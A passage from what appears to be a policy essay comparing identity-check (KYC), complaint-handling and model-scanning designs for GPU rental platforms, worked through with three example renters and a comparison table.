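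One argument against identity checks is that they could harm honest renters. The coalition argues that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold their names and addresses, and that people under repressive governments would be harmed most. A platform might also have to refuse customers whose identity it cannot verify, such as a student whose country issues documents that the verification software doesn't recognize, or a researcher who has fled without a passport. Independent researchers have no university or company to arrange access for them, and some study the altered models that the checks are meant to make less accessible.

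Heim and colleagues answer privacy concerns partly by saying that their scheme is narrow and mostly concerns companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This answer fails for small rentals, because many renters are individuals. Ansari notes that monitoring people's queries intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training runs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*.

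There is little evidence about the benefits of identity checks. The coalition relies heavily on the telecommunications committee's conclusion that checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. But the committee also reported that nobody had shown it any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion is an informed judgment. The coalition also has a financial interest, since its members would pay for the checks. Its strongest point is that three years after the original order, the department still had no data on which rented services criminals used, how often they used them, or how much harm they did.

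One of the coalition's arguments applies less to the largest models. It told the department that a criminal could simply buy a used computer and connect to public Wi-Fi. That is enough to send phishing emails or attack a website, but not to run R1. Rented GPUs therefore provide something that is hard to get elsewhere, though criminals may not need it.

### Four designs and three renters

The balance depends on the design, and it is easier to compare designs with particular renters in mind.

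- A student rents eight H200s for one evening to test an altered copy of R1 for a thesis. This costs $169.
- A small law firm uses the published R1 on the same kind of machine to search its clients' confidential files. At ten hours every working day, it pays about $9,300 a month.
- A fraud group writes phishing emails with an ordinary open-weight model. It gets its machine from a reseller, which rents from the platform and accepts cryptocurrency.

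The table assumes the rules apply only to the platform, not to the reseller. It lists two versions of the threshold design because they produce different results.

| Design | Student | Law firm | Fraud group | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC for everyone | Shows a passport, then rents | Identifies its owners, then rents | Continues, hidden behind the reseller | Who opened each account |
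| KYC above $5,000 a month | No check | Identifies its owners, then rents | Continues, hidden behind the reseller | Who its large customers are |
| KYC above 350 GB of GPU memory | Shows a passport, then rents | Identifies its owners, then rents | Continues, hidden behind the reseller | Who could run R1 |
| Better response to complaints | No change | No change | Loses its machine if a complaint leads there | Which account a reported harm came from |
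| Automated recognition of altered models | Probably stopped | Has to accept scans of its disk | Continues | Which known model files customers have |

Requiring identity checks (KYC) for everyone who rents GPUs would not stop the student, the law firm or the fraud group. It would give the police the student's name if the thesis project caused harm, and it would deter anyone unwilling to leave a name. Checking the law firm takes more work than checking the student but doesn't involve its clients' files. To affect the fraud group, the law would also have to cover the reseller. The group would then need a false identity, someone willing to open an account for it, or a reseller in another country. Each of these costs money and may leave evidence, so a rule for resellers would probably do more against organized fraud than another check on people who rent directly.

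**Requiring KYC above a spending threshold** would check the wrong customer here. The law firm passes $5,000 in its third week, while the student could run an altered model for 29 evenings a month without being checked. Customers can also stay below the threshold by dividing their spending among accounts. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people split their deposits to avoid the reports until Congress made that a crime.

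A memory threshold is harder to get around. The GPUs running a model constantly exchange data, so a renter can't split R1 across eight platforms and still run it at a useful speed. The limit would have to count gigabytes instead of GPUs, since seven H100s are enough for R1 at 4 bits. A limit of about 350 GB would cover that version without affecting people who rent a few gaming cards. It would miss smaller models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash, and regulators would face pressure to lower it with every advance in compression.

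Runpod could introduce something similar without a new law by lowering its spending limit for new customers, which is now $80 an hour. If the limit were $20 an hour, new customers could not rent eight H200s until they had verified their identity or built up a payment history. But they could still rent eight A100s, which cost $16.72 an hour and can also run R1 at 4 bits.

**Better response to complaints** is the approach the coalition prefers. It wants the government to work with companies on best practices for detecting and stopping abuse, and the telecommunications committee recommended that the government do this before considering KYC. For GPU platforms, this could mean recording which account used which machine and IP address, answering serious complaints within a day, and requiring resellers to do the same. The coalition warns that KYC could draw money and staff away from this work.

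The student and the law firm would notice nothing. The fraud group would lose its machine if it sent emails from it and a victim reported the address. If it copied the emails to another computer first, nobody would have a reason to complain to the platform. This design therefore works much better against attacks that come from rented machines than against text written on them. It also falls short when a complaint is justified but the account belongs to someone using a stolen card.

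**Automated recognition.** A platform could compare the files on its machines with a list of known altered models, much as online services compare images with lists of known abuse material. Of the three renters, the student is the one this would most likely stop, because the student downloads a well-known altered model and has no reason to hide it. A research exemption would help, but somebody would have to review the applications.

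The fraud group would pass, because a model with its refusals intact will write a polite email about an unpaid invoice. A group that did want an altered model could evade the list with any small change to the files. A more tolerant comparison could catch small changes, but it would require the platform to read the weights themselves and would also flag harmless fine-tuned versions.

The law firm has the most to lose from scanning, though it does nothing wrong. Even if the software looked only for model files, it would need access to a disk that also holds clients' documents, and the firm would have to explain this to its clients. The firm might move to a machine with confidential computing, where the host cannot read the files. The platform would then have to either stop offering such machines or exempt them from scanning, which would give everyone else a way to avoid it.
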